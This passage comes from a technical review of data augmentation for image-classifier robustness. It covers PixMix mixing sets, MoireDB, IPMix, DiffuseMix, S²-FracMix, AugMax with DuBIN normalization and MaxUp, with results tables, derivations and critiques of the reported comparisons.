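- StyleGAN: the output of an untrained image generator
- FractalDB: black-and-white fractals from a formula

The fifth alternative is a set of 300,000 real photographs from the web. The first row below repeats the earlier result for altered copies only. All numbers are percentages, and lower is better. The calibration error was measured on CIFAR-100-C.

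| Mixing set | Clean error | mCE | Calibration error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 34.1 | 15.5 | 96.7 |
| StyleGAN | 20.4 | 37.3 | 14.9 | 97.0 |
| Dead Leaves | 21.3 | 36.2 | 15.8 | 94.1 |
| Spectrum, colour and wavelet | 20.7 | 36.1 | 15.9 | 94.4 |
| 300,000 photographs | 19.6 | 34.5 | 12.9 | 94.7 |
| FractalDB | 20.3 | 33.9 | 12.0 | 98.2 |
| Fractal art | 20.3 | 32.3 | 8.7 | 95.5 |
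| Visualizations | 21.5 | 30.3 | 9.9 | 91.5 |
| Fractal art and visualizations | 20.3 | 30.5 | 8.1 | 92.9 |

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that structural complexity in the mixing set is important, because their own pictures do much better than the alternatives. But compared with using no pictures (the first row), four of the five alternatives give a higher mCE, and FractalDB improves it by only 0.2 points. Real photographs are full of contours and junctions, and FractalDB consists of fractals, yet neither helps much with corrupted images, so structure alone is evidently not enough. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the fractal art is in colour and that people designed and selected it to look interesting, whereas FractalDB is black and white and only weakly curated. The experiment changes all of these properties together, so it can't show which one matters.

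The comparison also leaves out plain noise, so it does not directly test the claim that organization helps more than randomness. The evidence for calibration is somewhat better. Compared with mixing in no pictures, FractalDB and the photographs each lower the calibration error by about three points, and fractal art lowers it by nearly seven. Real photographs give the lowest clean error in the table, so they could suit a user who cares mainly about ordinary accuracy and does not need the larger robustness gains.

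### Fractals, visualizations or both

Visualizations alone have a slightly lower mCE than the full set on CIFAR-100, 30.3 against 30.5. That difference is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The gap is larger on ImageNet, where Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers with three of the sets:

| Mixing set | Clean error | mCE | Error on ImageNet-C̄ | Flip rate | Calibration error on ImageNet-C | Calibration error on ImageNet-C̄ |
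|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 23.9 | 78.2 | 61.0 | 58.0 | 12.0 | 20.7 |
| Fractal art | 22.0 | 68.2 | 47.4 | 52.6 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Visualizations from a ResNet only | 22.1 | 64.3 | 45.3 | 50.7 | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| Fractal art and visualizations | 22.6 | 65.8 | 44.3 | 51.1 | 6.3 | 5.8 |

The combination gives better calibration, especially on ImageNet-C̄, where it also lowers error by one point. On CIFAR-100 it also lowers the clean error, which is 21.5% with visualizations alone and 21.3% with standard training. On ImageNet, however, the combination has a higher clean error than either set alone. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as the best-performing set on ImageNet, which is true for calibration and ImageNet-C̄ but not for clean error, mCE or flip rate.

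The last two rows differ in more than the fractals, because the full set contains visualizations from several kinds of network. The fractals may therefore not be the cause of the 1.5-point rise in mCE. Someone who cares only about standard corruptions could start with visualizations, while the full set is a better choice for anyone who relies on the classifier's confidence.

Since the visualizations come from trained networks, a new classifier might benefit simply by picking up knowledge from stronger networks, an effect called knowledge distillation. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this by using only visualizations from a ResNet trained on the same data as the classifier. These worked well, so the gain on ImageNet does not require a stronger network. Some of the gain on CIFAR could still come from extra data, because the networks behind those visualizations had mostly been trained on ImageNet,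 which has over 20 times as many training images.

### MoireDB: patterns from a formula

Matsuo and colleagues see three practical problems with PixMix's original pictures. Some of the fractal art is copyrighted, which makes commercial use of PixMix questionable. Making the feature visualizations requires several networks trained on large image collections. Both kinds are hard to produce in large numbers. Their replacement, MoireDB, consists of moiré patterns, the fringes that appear when one set of stripes or rings overlaps another.

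Each MoireDB picture measures 512 by 512 pixels and contains one, two or three patterns of concentric rings. For each pattern, the program draws a centre at random, with coordinates between 0 and 600, and a frequency $\nu$ between 0.01 and 0.05. The brightness at a distance $r$ from the centre follows a cosine,

$$g = \big(V_M \cos(\nu \pi r) + 1\big) \times 255,$$

where $V_M$ is the strength of the variation. The program then averages the patterns. As printed, the formula gives values centred on 255, the usual maximum for an 8-bit image, so anyone who reimplements it needs to rescale the result, for example by halving it. The distance between rings is $2/\nu$, or 40 to 200 pixels.

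The fringes follow from a trigonometric identity. Averaging two ring patterns of equal strength gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\cos(\pi\nu_1 r_1) + \cos(\pi\nu_2 r_2)\big] = \cos\!\Big(\tfrac{\pi(\nu_1 r_1 + \nu_2 r_2)}{2}\Big)\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{\pi(\nu_1 r_1 - \nu_2 r_2)}{2}\Big).$$

The first factor is a fine ripple. The second varies more slowly across the picture and makes the ripple fade in and out, producing visible fringes. Pictures with a single ring pattern have no interference, so they show only rings.

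Matsuo and colleagues generated 14,230 pictures, as many as in the fractal set, and used them in the unchanged PixMix pipeline to train a Wide ResNet for 100 epochs. They compared these pictures with fractal art, visualizations, FractalDB and VisualAtom, another set of formula-generated shapes. The standard-training figures come from the PixMix paper.

| Mixing set | mCE on CIFAR-10-C | mCE on CIFAR-100-C | Adversarial error, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial error, CIFAR-100 |
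|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 26.4 | 50.0 | 91.3 | 96.8 |
| FractalDB | 11.9 | 35.0 | 92.2 | 98.5 |
| VisualAtom | 10.8 | 33.4 | 93.9 | 98.5 |
| Fractal art | 10.8 | 33.3 | 82.0 | 93.2 |
| Visualizations | 9.5 | 30.3 | 78.6 | 92.3 |
| MoireDB | 9.4 | 30.9 | 84.2 | 95.4 |

On CIFAR-100-C, feature visualizations score 0.6 points better than MoireDB, and MoireDB's lead of 0.1 on CIFAR-10-C is too small to mean much. These results don't support the MoireDB paper's claim that its pictures give more robustness than any other set on both corruption benchmarks. Feature visualizations and fractal art also do better than MoireDB against adversarial attacks. MoireDB does clearly beat the other formula-generated sets, and it beats fractal art on corruptions. The comparison leaves out PixMix's default set, which combines fractals and feature visualizations, and it doesn't cover calibration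 or ImageNet.

The errors for individual corruptions are more informative. Averaged within each family of CIFAR-100-C corruptions, they are:

| Mixing set | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FractalDB | 42.5 | 37.0 | 26.1 | 36.3 |
| Fractal art | 36.8 | 37.0 | 27.7 | 32.5 |
| Visualizations | 29.9 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 31.1 |
| MoireDB | 35.8 | 31.2 | 26.5 | 31.5 |

The choice of pictures hardly affects errors on weather corruptions, but it changes errors on noise by more than 12 points. The other large differences are on glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. On glass blur, the error is 39.8% with MoireDB, 45.8% with visualizations and 60.4% with fractal art. All of these corruptions damage fine detail. The differences may be because a good mixing set needs strong texture at a scale close to single pixels, which early-layer visualizations have plenty of.

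This would also fit MoireDB's results better than structural complexity does, since fewer than a dozen numbers define each of its pictures. If the pictures shrink to CIFAR's 32 pixels, their rings are only about 2.5 to 12.5 pixels apart. The same rings would be much farther apart on ImageNet images, which are 224 pixels wide, so MoireDB may need higher frequencies there.

Matsuo and colleagues chose moiré patterns because they hypothesized that pictures related to optical illusions make classifiers more robust. They did not include a control with similar texture but no illusion, so they did not test that explanation. For commercial projects, MoireDB avoids the copyright problem and costs little to produce. A team that already has a trained classifier could also generate its own visualizations from it. The ResNet-only result on ImageNet suggests that this may work at least as well, although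 it takes more computing.

### Mixing fractals at several scales

PixMix always mixes the partner picture into the whole photograph. In IPMix, Huang and colleagues combine mixing at three levels. At the pixel level, a fractal covers the whole photograph. At the patch level, it covers only a rectangle of random size and position. At the image level, no fractal is involved, and the photograph goes through an ordinary operation such as a change of sharpness. One formula describes both kinds of fractal mixing,

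$$\tilde{x} = B \odot x_1 + (1 - B) \odot x_2,$$

where $x_1$ is the photograph, $x_2$ the fractal and $\odot$ multiplies the two pictures pixel by pixel. The mask $B$ equals a random number $\lambda$ inside the patch and 1 outside it, so the photograph stays unchanged outside the patch. If the patch is the whole image, the result is pixel-level mixing.

IPMix also varies how the two pictures combine. Besides adding and multiplying, it can take each pixel or each colour value at random from either the photograph or the fractal. Some patches are squares and others are long, thin "scars". As in AugMix, it averages several chains with random weights and blends in the original photograph.

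With a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the clean error was 4.0% for IPMix and 4.1% for PixMix, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. Huang and colleagues report that IPMix is insensitive to the choice of mixing set, whereas the choice mattered in the PixMix ablation. This may be because IPMix gets more of its variety from the mixing itself.

PixMix also states that its image-level operations don't overlap with the ImageNet-C corruptions, but the operations it lists include brightness, which is one of the 15 corruptions. Anyone who uses its corruption results should check which operations the code applies.

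### A fractal over a generated picture

The fractal plays a smaller part in the method of Islam, Zaheer and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseMix*. A diffusion model, which generates or edits pictures according to a text instruction, first changes the style of the whole training photograph. The model is InstructPix2Pix, and the program picks one of nine styles at random, such as "snowy", "sunset" or "watercolor art". It then joins one half of the original photograph to the other half of the edited version, split horizontally or vertically, so that the classifier always sees some of the real image. Finally it blends in a random fractal $F$ over the whole joined picture $H$:

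$$A = 0.8\,H + 0.2\,F.$$

This blend is much gentler than a PixMix multiplicative round. A pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.48 under a black fractal and 0.68 under a white one, so the fractal can't erase the object. Islam and colleagues also add it for a different reason, mainly to keep the classifier from overfitting to the generated content.

DiffuseMix raised top-1 accuracy over standard training by 6.17 points on CIFAR-100 and by 2.95 points on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. These gains come from the complete method, which also trains with the JSD loss, so we can't tell from them how much the fractal contributes. DiffuseMix is an option for someone who mainly wants higher clean accuracy and has the compute to run a diffusion model over the training set.

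### Fractals in the salient regions

Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *S²-FracMix*, add fractals only to salient patches because they argue that fractals over the whole image disrupt essential content. For each photograph, the program:

1. computes a saliency map, an estimate of which pixels stand out
2. cuts one patch at half and another at a quarter of the image's height and width, and keeps those with enough salient area
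3. blends each patch with a random fractal, using 20% fractal and 80% patch
4. rotates the salient part of the patch by up to 30 degrees and blurs the rest
5. enlarges each patch to the size of the full image, averages the patches and blends them with the original photograph, using a random weight between 0 and 1

The fifth step weakens the claim that the background stays free of fractals. The program enlarges a patch to the full image size after adding the fractal, so the fractal texture covers the whole final image, making up 10% of it on average and never more than 20%. The fourth step uses blur, which is one of the corruption families in CIFAR-100-C, so part of any gain there may come from training on something close to the test.

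To test the placement, Islam and colleagues trained classifiers on Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs of 196 car models. Accuracy was 92.78% with fractals in the salient patches and 92.27% with fractals over the entire image, a difference of about 41 of the 8,041 test photographs. They also report 86.73% for PixMix and attribute their lead to the targeted placement, but judging by their own test, placement seems to explain only a small part of the six-point gap.

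The size of the fractal library made even less difference. Accuracy on Stanford Cars was 90.54% with 100 or 200 fractals and 90.56% with 400 or more, a difference of less than two test photographs. Islam and colleagues use 400 fractals and suggest that the library works as a source of structured noise, which needs only modest variety. This is useful for anyone who wants a small, copyright-free set, but the result might not carry over to PixMix, which mixes fractals in more strongly.

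They also give a mathematical account of why the fractals help. It treats the fractal as a small random disturbance with an average of zero and expands the loss to second order. Because the fractal enters with weight $0.2(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the random weight of the original photograph, the average loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(T(x))] + \frac{0.2^2}{6}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{tr}(H\,\Sigma)\big].$$

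Here $T(x)$ is the photograph after the rotation and blur, $H$ measures how sharply the loss curves around it, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the fractal disturbance. The factor 1/6 is the 1/2 from the expansion times 1/3, the average of $(1-\alpha)^2$. Training therefore favours classifiers whose loss changes smoothly when such patterns appear. Only the covariance of the fractals enters the formula, so random noise with the same covariance would do equally well. The formula supports adding some kind of patterned disturbance, but gives no reason to prefer fractals.

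### Where the S²-FracMix baselines come from

Islam and colleagues compare S²-FracMix with PixMix, AugMix, Mixup, CutMix and Outlier Exposure on five safety measures. All 25 baseline figures are identical to the CIFAR-100 results in the PixMix paper's main comparison, which would not happen if the baselines had been trained independently. The PixMix paper contains two slightly different sets of results for Outlier Exposure, with corruption errors of 51.5 and 50.3, and the figures Islam and colleagues give match those in the main comparison. Reusing published baselines is common, and Islam and colleagues say they took other baselines from an earlier paper. For these five, they write only that they follow PixMix's evaluation protocol.

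The copied figures come from a Wide ResNet trained for 100 epochs, whereas Islam and colleagues describe training other networks for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100. Their lead over PixMix, 27.8 against 30.5 in mCE and 7.12% against 8.1% in calibration error, may therefore partly reflect the training. The 27.8 is also hard to reconcile with their separate test on CIFAR-100-C, where a ResNet-18 trained with S²-FracMix reached 53.84% accuracy, an error of about 46%. CutMix's error is similar in both comparisons, 53% and 51.5%, so a difference in the test itself probably doesn't explain the gap.

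Islam and colleagues also claim a clean error of 19.8%, against 22.6% for PixMix. But the 22.6% is PixMix's error on ImageNet. Its error on CIFAR-100 is 20.3%, so the lead shrinks from 2.8 points to 0.5 if the 19.8% is a CIFAR-100 result, as the rest of the comparison implies. It would be better to choose between the two methods after a comparison that trains both on the same network.

The follow-up, *InstructMixup*, applies a generative edit to each salient patch before mixing in the fractal. A program prepares the edits in advance and discards any that a pretrained classifier no longer assigns to the right class. Real fractals do not average to zero, although the mathematical account assumed they did, so *InstructMixup* treats their average as part of the transformation.

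A ResNet-18 reaches 82.94% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 82.74% for S²-FracMix. The improvement is exactly 0.20 points in eight of ten combinations of network and dataset, and exactly 0.30 in the other two. Separate training runs rarely differ by such regular amounts, so these gains need independent replication before they can justify the extra generative step.

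## Training on the worst mixture with AugMax

PixMix and its successors change the images that go into a mixture. AugMax mixes the same kinds of images as AugMix, but searches for the proportions that make the mixture hardest for the current classifier to classify.

### Diversity and hardness

Wang and colleagues start from two properties that make augmented images useful, diversity and hardness. A diverse set of images covers many kinds of change, so a new corruption probably resembles something the classifier has trained on. A hard image is one that the classifier currently gets wrong or nearly wrong, so training on it can correct a weakness. AugMix provides diversity, but it draws its mixtures without regard to the classifier. Late in training, the classifier already handles many of them, so training on them improves it little.

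Adversarial training provides hardness, but its changes to the pixels are usually barely visible. It helps against deliberate attacks but does little against corruptions. In the AugMix paper, by Hendrycks and colleagues, the average error of four networks on CIFAR-100-C was 55.6% with standard training, 55.2% with adversarial training and 38.3% with AugMix. On CIFAR-10-C the figures were 29.0%, 27.2% and 12.5%. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) attributes this to adversarially trained models breaking down when the test images differ a lot from the training images, as corrupted images do.

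AugMax gets diverse images from AugMix's random augmentation chains, which change an image far more than a pixel attack does. It makes these images hard to classify by choosing the mixing proportions adversarially.

### The objective

For a training image $x$, draw three augmentation chains as in AugMix, and write the mixture as

$$g(x; m, w) = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x).$$

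The number $m$ sets how much of the original remains, and $w$ divides the rest among the chains. If $f_\theta$ is the classifier with parameters $\theta$ and $y$ is the true label, AugMax trains according to

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{m,\,w}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(g(x; m, w)),\, y\big)\Big], \qquad 0 \le m \le 1,\quad w_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

The inner part searches for the proportions that give the highest loss, and the outer part adjusts the network to lower that loss. The expectation is over the training images and the random draws of operations, so the search doesn't choose the operations.

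This leaves the search only three numbers to adjust, $m$ and two of the weights, which determine the third. An attack on the pixels of a CIFAR image can change 3,072. The possible mixtures of one image fill a tetrahedron whose corners are the original and the three chain images. If the three chains happen to be mild, no choice of proportions produces a hard mixture.

A perfect search for the worst mixture could undo the mixing and lose some of AugMix's gain, since mixing is one of its main sources. If the loss changed linearly with the pixels, its highest value would always lie at a corner of the tetrahedron, where the "mixture" is a single chain. Real losses curve, so the worst point can lie elsewhere. A thorough search would still often end near a corner, but AugMax's search is far from thorough.

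### The search step by step

Ordinary gradient steps on $w$ would soon produce weights that are negative or don't sum to one. Wang and colleagues avoid this by searching over three unrestricted numbers $p = (p_1, p_2, p_3)$ and computing the weights with the softmax function:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{p_i}}{e^{p_1} + e^{p_2} + e^{p_3}}.$$

Any values of $p$ give positive weights that sum to one. The gradient with respect to $p$ has a simple reading. Let $G_i$ be the rate at which the loss rises with $w_i$. Then

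$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p_i} = w_i\Big(G_i - \sum_j w_j G_j\Big),$$

so a chain's number goes up if that chain harms the classifier more than the current weighted average does, and down if it harms it less. Because the three derivatives sum to zero, they can never all be positive, and the search always takes weight from some chains to give it to others.

The algorithm for one image is:

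1. Draw $m$ at random between 0 and 1, and draw random starting values for $p$.
2. Compute $w = \text{softmax}(p)$, build the mixture and run the classifier on it.
3. If the classifier gives the wrong class, stop and keep this mixture.
4. Otherwise compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $m$ and $p$, and move each number by 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss:
$$m \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(m + 0.1\,\text{sign}(\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial m),\, 0,\, 1\big), \qquad p \leftarrow p + 0.1\,\text{sign}(\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial p).$$
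5. Return to step 2 until the number of moves reaches its limit.

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient component, so a chain's weight moves by the same amount whether the chain affects the loss slightly or greatly. If the loss is close to linear over such a short distance, this step raises it the most among all steps that change each number by at most 0.1. Only $m$ needs clipping, which keeps it between 0 and 1.

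Wang and colleagues stop the search at the first misclassification to save computing time. This also limits how hard the images are, because step 3 keeps the first mixture that fools the classifier, even if a few more moves would have found a harder one. Early in training the classifier gets most images wrong, so most searches end almost at once and the images are close to ordinary random mixtures. As the classifier improves, the searches grow longer and the images get harder without a preset schedule.

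The maximum number of moves is uncertain. In the main text, Wang and colleagues give 5 for ImageNet and 10 for the smaller datasets, but their appendix gives 5 for all experiments. The training commands in their repository use 10 on CIFAR, but the example command for testing a CIFAR-10 model points to a folder whose name contains "5-0.1", which appears to mean five moves of size 0.1. Anyone who reproduces the CIFAR results should record which value they used, because it changes how far the search can go.

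### How far the search can go

Suppose an image starts with equal weights and $m = 0.6$. Suppose also that the first chain harms the classifier most, so the gradient signs for $p$ are (+, −, −) at every step, and that the loss rises as $m$ falls. If the classifier is never fooled, the mixture changes like this:

| Moves | Mixing weights $w$ | Original in the image (%) | First chain (%) | Each other chain (%) |
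|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 60 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 1 | (0.38, 0.31, 0.31) | 50 | 19.0 | 15.5 |
| 5 | (0.58, 0.21, 0.21) | 10 | 51.8 | 19.1 |
| 10 | (0.79, 0.11, 0.11) | 0 | 78.7 | 10.7 |

After one move, $p = (0.1, -0.1, -0.1)$. The exponentials are 1.105, 0.905 and 0.905, and dividing each by their sum gives the weights in the second row.

One move can multiply the ratio between two weights by at most $e^{0.2}$, or 1.22. Five moves can multiply it by up to 2.7, and ten moves by up to 7.4. The weights therefore never reach zero, and after five moves they still depend heavily on the random start.

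Random draws often give more lopsided mixtures than a five-move search that starts from equal weights. With AugMix's Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) distribution, the largest of the three weights averages 0.61. It exceeds the search's 0.58 in about 54% of draws, and the 0.79 of a ten-move search in about 14%. But AugMax pushes the weight towards the most harmful chain in every image, while the chain that AugMix weights most heavily is the most harmful of the three only a third of the time.

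The search can change $m$ much more. Five moves can shift it by 0.5, half its range, and ten can cover all of it. If $m$ starts uniformly between 0 and 1 and lowering it always raises the loss, then among images that never fool the classifier, half contain nothing of the original after five moves, and all contain nothing of it after ten. Losing the original may be harmless in these images because the classifier still recognizes them. But AugMax images as a group contain less of the original than AugMix images, which are half original on average.

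### The training loss

AugMax trains on three versions of each image: the clean one, an ordinary AugMix image with random weights, and the AugMax image from the search. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\text{JS}\big(f_\theta(x);\; f_\theta(x_{\text{augmix}});\; f_\theta(x_{\text{augmax}})\big).$$

This is AugMix's loss with the adversarial image in place of one of the two random mixtures.

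Keeping one random AugMix image in the loss may matter because the AugMax search tends to move images away from the original. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* argues that a new augmentation should first fill the region close to the original image densely with samples. AugMix does this, and methods that leave the region sparse produce more robust models when combined with it. By this criterion, the AugMix image would supply the nearby samples that the search tends to miss.

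The constant $\lambda$ is 10 by default on CIFAR and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images, and 12 on ImageNet. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to agreement between the versions relative to the label. In the earlier two-class example, the JSD loss was 0.19, and the clean image had a probability of 0.9 for the first class. If that class is correct, the classification loss is $-\log 0.9$, about 0.11. With $\lambda = 10$, the consistency term is 1.9, far larger than the classification loss. With $\lambda = 1$, the two terms are of similar size. Wang and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ in one experiment, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

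### Why AugMax needs its own normalization layer

A convolutional network passes an image through many channels, each a map of where some pattern occurs. Normalization layers keep the values in these channels within a steady range. The usual kind, batch normalization, subtracts a channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and it computes both over all the images that the network processes together:

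$$\hat z = \frac{z - \mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}.$$

This works well if the images have similar statistics, but AugMax images have different statistics from clean ones. Suppose that in one channel the clean images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the augmented images have mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A batch with equal numbers of both has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.41. After normalization, the clean images have a mean of about −0.71 and the augmented ones about +0.71, so neither group has the mean of 0 that the layer is meant to produce.

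Separate batch normalizations for clean and augmented images solve this problem, because each group gets its own mean and standard deviation. They do not help with differences inside the augmented group. One AugMax image might have a channel mean of −1 and another a mean of 5. Their average is 2, and both stay far from the centre after normalization. Instance normalization deals with this case by using the mean and standard deviation of each image alone:

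$$\hat z = \frac{z - \mu_{\text{image}}}{\sigma_{\text{image}}}.$$

DuBIN (Dual-Batch-and-Instance Normalization) combines the two. Half of the channels go through instance normalization, and the other half go through one of two batch normalizations, depending on whether the image is clean or augmented. The wider spread of AugMax images makes training harder. The "instance-wise feature heterogeneity" that Wang and colleagues want to remove is the second problem above, the differences between individual augmented images.

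Instance normalization also removes each channel's average response and contrast, which can help to identify an object. Applying it to only half the channels keeps that information in the other half.

DuBIN makes AugMax harder to adopt than PixMix, which leaves the network unchanged. A team that starts from a pretrained classifier with ordinary batch normalization has to convert those layers first. Users also have to choose which of the two batch normalizations to use in deployment, where photographs aren't labeled as clean or corrupted.

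### Where the gain comes from

An improvement of AugMax with DuBIN over plain AugMix could come from the adversarial weights, from the new layer or from both. Wang and colleagues trained each combination with three random seeds and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C:

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (%) | Gain over AugMix (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 89.01 | – |
| AugMix with DuBIN | 89.74 | 0.73 |
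| AugMax without instance normalization | 89.60 ± 0.62 | 0.59 |
| AugMax with DuBIN | 90.67 | 1.66 |

Adding DuBIN to AugMix without adversarial search gains 0.73 points, nearly half of the full improvement. Adversarial search without instance normalization gains 0.59 points, less than the 0.62-point spread between its training runs, so this row isn't firm evidence that adversarial weights help on their own. Using both gains 1.66 points, more than the sum of the separate gains (1.32).

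The fairest estimate of the search's contribution is the 0.93-point difference between AugMax and AugMix when both use DuBIN. Error falls from 10.26% to 9.33%, or by about a tenth. Three seeds per row are few for a difference this small, though the order of the rows is consistent with Wang and colleagues' explanation that adversarial images and the new layer should be used together. A user who wants an improvement with less computation could use DuBIN without the search.

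The best-known figures for AugMax are larger. Wang and colleagues report that AugMax with DuBIN beats earlier methods by 3.03 points on CIFAR-10-C, 3.49 on CIFAR-100-C and 1.82 on Tiny ImageNet-C, with a smaller lead on ImageNet-C. The 3.03-point gain is almost twice the 1.66-point gain in the ablation, so it must come from a different comparison, perhaps with another network. It also includes the gain from DuBIN.

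In the main results, a ResNet-18 trained with AugMax and DuBIN reaches 65.75% accuracy on CIFAR-100-C, an error of 34.25%. PixMix's mCE on the same test is 30.5, but it was measured on a Wide ResNet, so the two results are weak evidence of which method would do better on the same network.

### Other ways of combining variety and hardness

AugMax is one of several ways to bring adversarial search into AugMix, and most of the others that Wang and colleagues tried did badly. These are accuracies on CIFAR-100-C:

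| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-100-C (%) |
|---|---|
| AugMax | 64.02 |
| AdvMix | 56.89 |
| AugMix with adversarial training | 51.39 |
| AdvMax | 38.65 |

Wang and colleagues also test AdvMix and AdvMax, two variants that use adversarial search differently from AugMax. AdvMax performs worst by a wide margin. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports 49.40% for a similar network, a PreActResNet-18, with its baseline training. The two papers' training set-ups probably differ, but a gap of almost 11 points suggests that AdvMax is worse than baseline training. Making training images harder can therefore hurt, and the limits built into AugMax may be an important reason it works.

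*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* recommends pairing adversarial training with an augmentation such as AugMix, which produces images both close to and far from the original data, arguing that this can offset the weakness of adversarial training under severe shifts. The results on CIFAR-100-C are consistent with this. Adversarial training alone left the four networks in the AugMix paper at about 45% accuracy, and the pairing reached 51.39%. But AugMix alone averaged about 62% on those four networks. The pairing may help adversarial training, but it appears to lose much of what AugMix achieves by itself. It makes sense only for someone who needs protection against pixel attacks and accepts lower accuracy on corrupted images.

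The 64.02% for AugMax in this comparison is 1.73 points below the 65.75% in the main results, and Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. Their repository gives $\lambda = 1$ for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, so the lower score could come from a run with the default of 10. The conflicting step counts could also be the cause. Ordinary variation between training runs may account for part of the difference, although the runs on CIFAR-10-C varied by only about 0.6 points. The ranking is the same with either score, since the nearest alternative is seven points behind. But the difference matters to anyone who quotes AugMax's score on CIFAR-100-C, because it is larger than AugMax's whole gain over AugMix in the CIFAR-10-C ablation. If $\lambda$ is the cause, AugMax also needs more tuning than its default settings suggest.

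### MaxUp: picking the worst of a few random draws

A simpler way to find hard images is to draw several at random and keep the worst. Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *MaxUp*, make $N$ augmented copies of each image, run the classifier on all of them and train only on the copy with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i = 1,\dots,N}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x'_i),\, y\big)\Big].$$

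The method needs no gradient with respect to the image or the mixing weights, so it works with any augmentation, including non-differentiable ones.

Gong and colleagues explain its effect for the case in which each copy is the original plus a little Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Write $x'_i = x + z_i$. For small noise the loss of a copy is about $\mathcal{L}(x) + \nabla_x\mathcal{L} \cdot z_i$. The second term is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\|$. If training averages over the copies, these terms cancel out. If it takes the maximum, they do not, and the expected loss becomes

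$$\mathcal{L}(x) + c\,\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)\| + O(\sigma^2),$$

where $c$ is $\sigma$ times the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal numbers. For $N = 4$ that expected maximum is about 1.03, and for $N = 16$ about 1.77. MaxUp thus penalizes a classifier whose loss changes steeply with the pixels. The penalty grows slowly with the number of copies, roughly as $\sqrt{\log N}$, so four copies already give much of the effect of sixteen.

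A similar calculation shows what AugMax penalizes. To first order, the loss of a mixture exceeds the loss of the original by

$$(1-m)\sum_i w_i\, \nabla_x\mathcal{L} \cdot \big(\text{chain}_i(x) - x\big).$$

Gaussian noise moves the image equally in every direction in pixel space, whereas AugMax moves it only in the directions given by the drawn operations, with extra weight on the one in which the loss rises fastest. The cancellation under averaging also doesn't carry over, because it requires the augmented copies to average to the original, and rotated or posterized copies need not. Random mixing can therefore also penalize steep changes in the loss along some of these directions, which may be one reason AugMix does so well without any search.

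On ImageNet, Gong and colleagues applied MaxUp to CutMix, with four differently cut versions of each image. A ResNet-50 reached 78.9% accuracy, compared with 78.6% for CutMix alone, a difference of 150 of the 50,000 validation images. Six other networks, from small ones for mobile phones to a large EfficientNet, gained 0.2 to 0.5 points. These gains are consistent but small, and the theory for small Gaussian noise does not directly explain them, because CutMix pastes in large patches from other images.

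Gong and colleagues aimed mainly for high accuracy on clean images. Aggressive adversarial training lowers that accuracy, so they regard the mildness of their search as an advantage. They describe the extra computation as slight, since only the worst copy needs a backward pass (the computation of gradients). By a common rule of thumb, however, a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, so four extra forward passes roughly double the work of an ordinary training step.

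A control experiment for AugMax, modeled on MaxUp, would draw four ordinary AugMix versions of each training image and train on the one with the highest loss. Both the control and AugMax would use DuBIN. The control would search over operations as well as weights, without using gradients for the search. If it matched AugMax, the gradient steps would have no advantage over picking the worst of four random draws.

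### Searching over distortions

AdversarialAugment, also from 2021, searches for adversarial images by optimizing the parameters of an image-to-image network instead of mixing weights, according to Wang and colleagues' review of related methods. Such a network takes a picture and produces an altered version. DeepAugment perturbs these networks at random to make distorted images, so AdversarialAugment replaces random changes with adversarial ones, much as AugMax does for AugMix.

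AugMax can only re-weight three randomly chosen distortions. Changing the many parameters of an image-to-image network can produce blurs, textures and colour shifts that no list of operations contains. This wider search has a better chance of finding the classifier's real weaknesses, but it also has more ways to destroy the object. It therefore needs a limit on how far the parameters may move, whereas AugMax's mixtures always stay within the tetrahedron.

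### Does adversarial search beat random variety?

Evidence from outside the AugMix family suggests that much of the apparent benefit of adversarial augmentation comes from something other than the adversarial choice of operations. RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen operations, has outperformed several methods that search for the best augmentation policy, but not Adversarial AutoAugment, in which a second network learns to choose operations that raise the classifier's loss. *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations* (Blaas et al., 2021) found that random augmentation was still competitive with an optimal adversarial approach. The paper conjectures that Adversarial AutoAugment succeeds because its choices contain randomness, which creates a mild curriculum, a gradual change in difficulty during training.

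AugMax's early stop has a similar effect because its images become harder as the classifier improves. Training AugMix with operations that grow stronger on a fixed schedule would show whether increasing difficulty alone could produce the 0.93-point gain. The conjecture concerns how well classifiers generalize rather than corrupted images in particular, so it gives a reason to run this test but doesn't settle whether increasing difficulty explains AugMax's gain.

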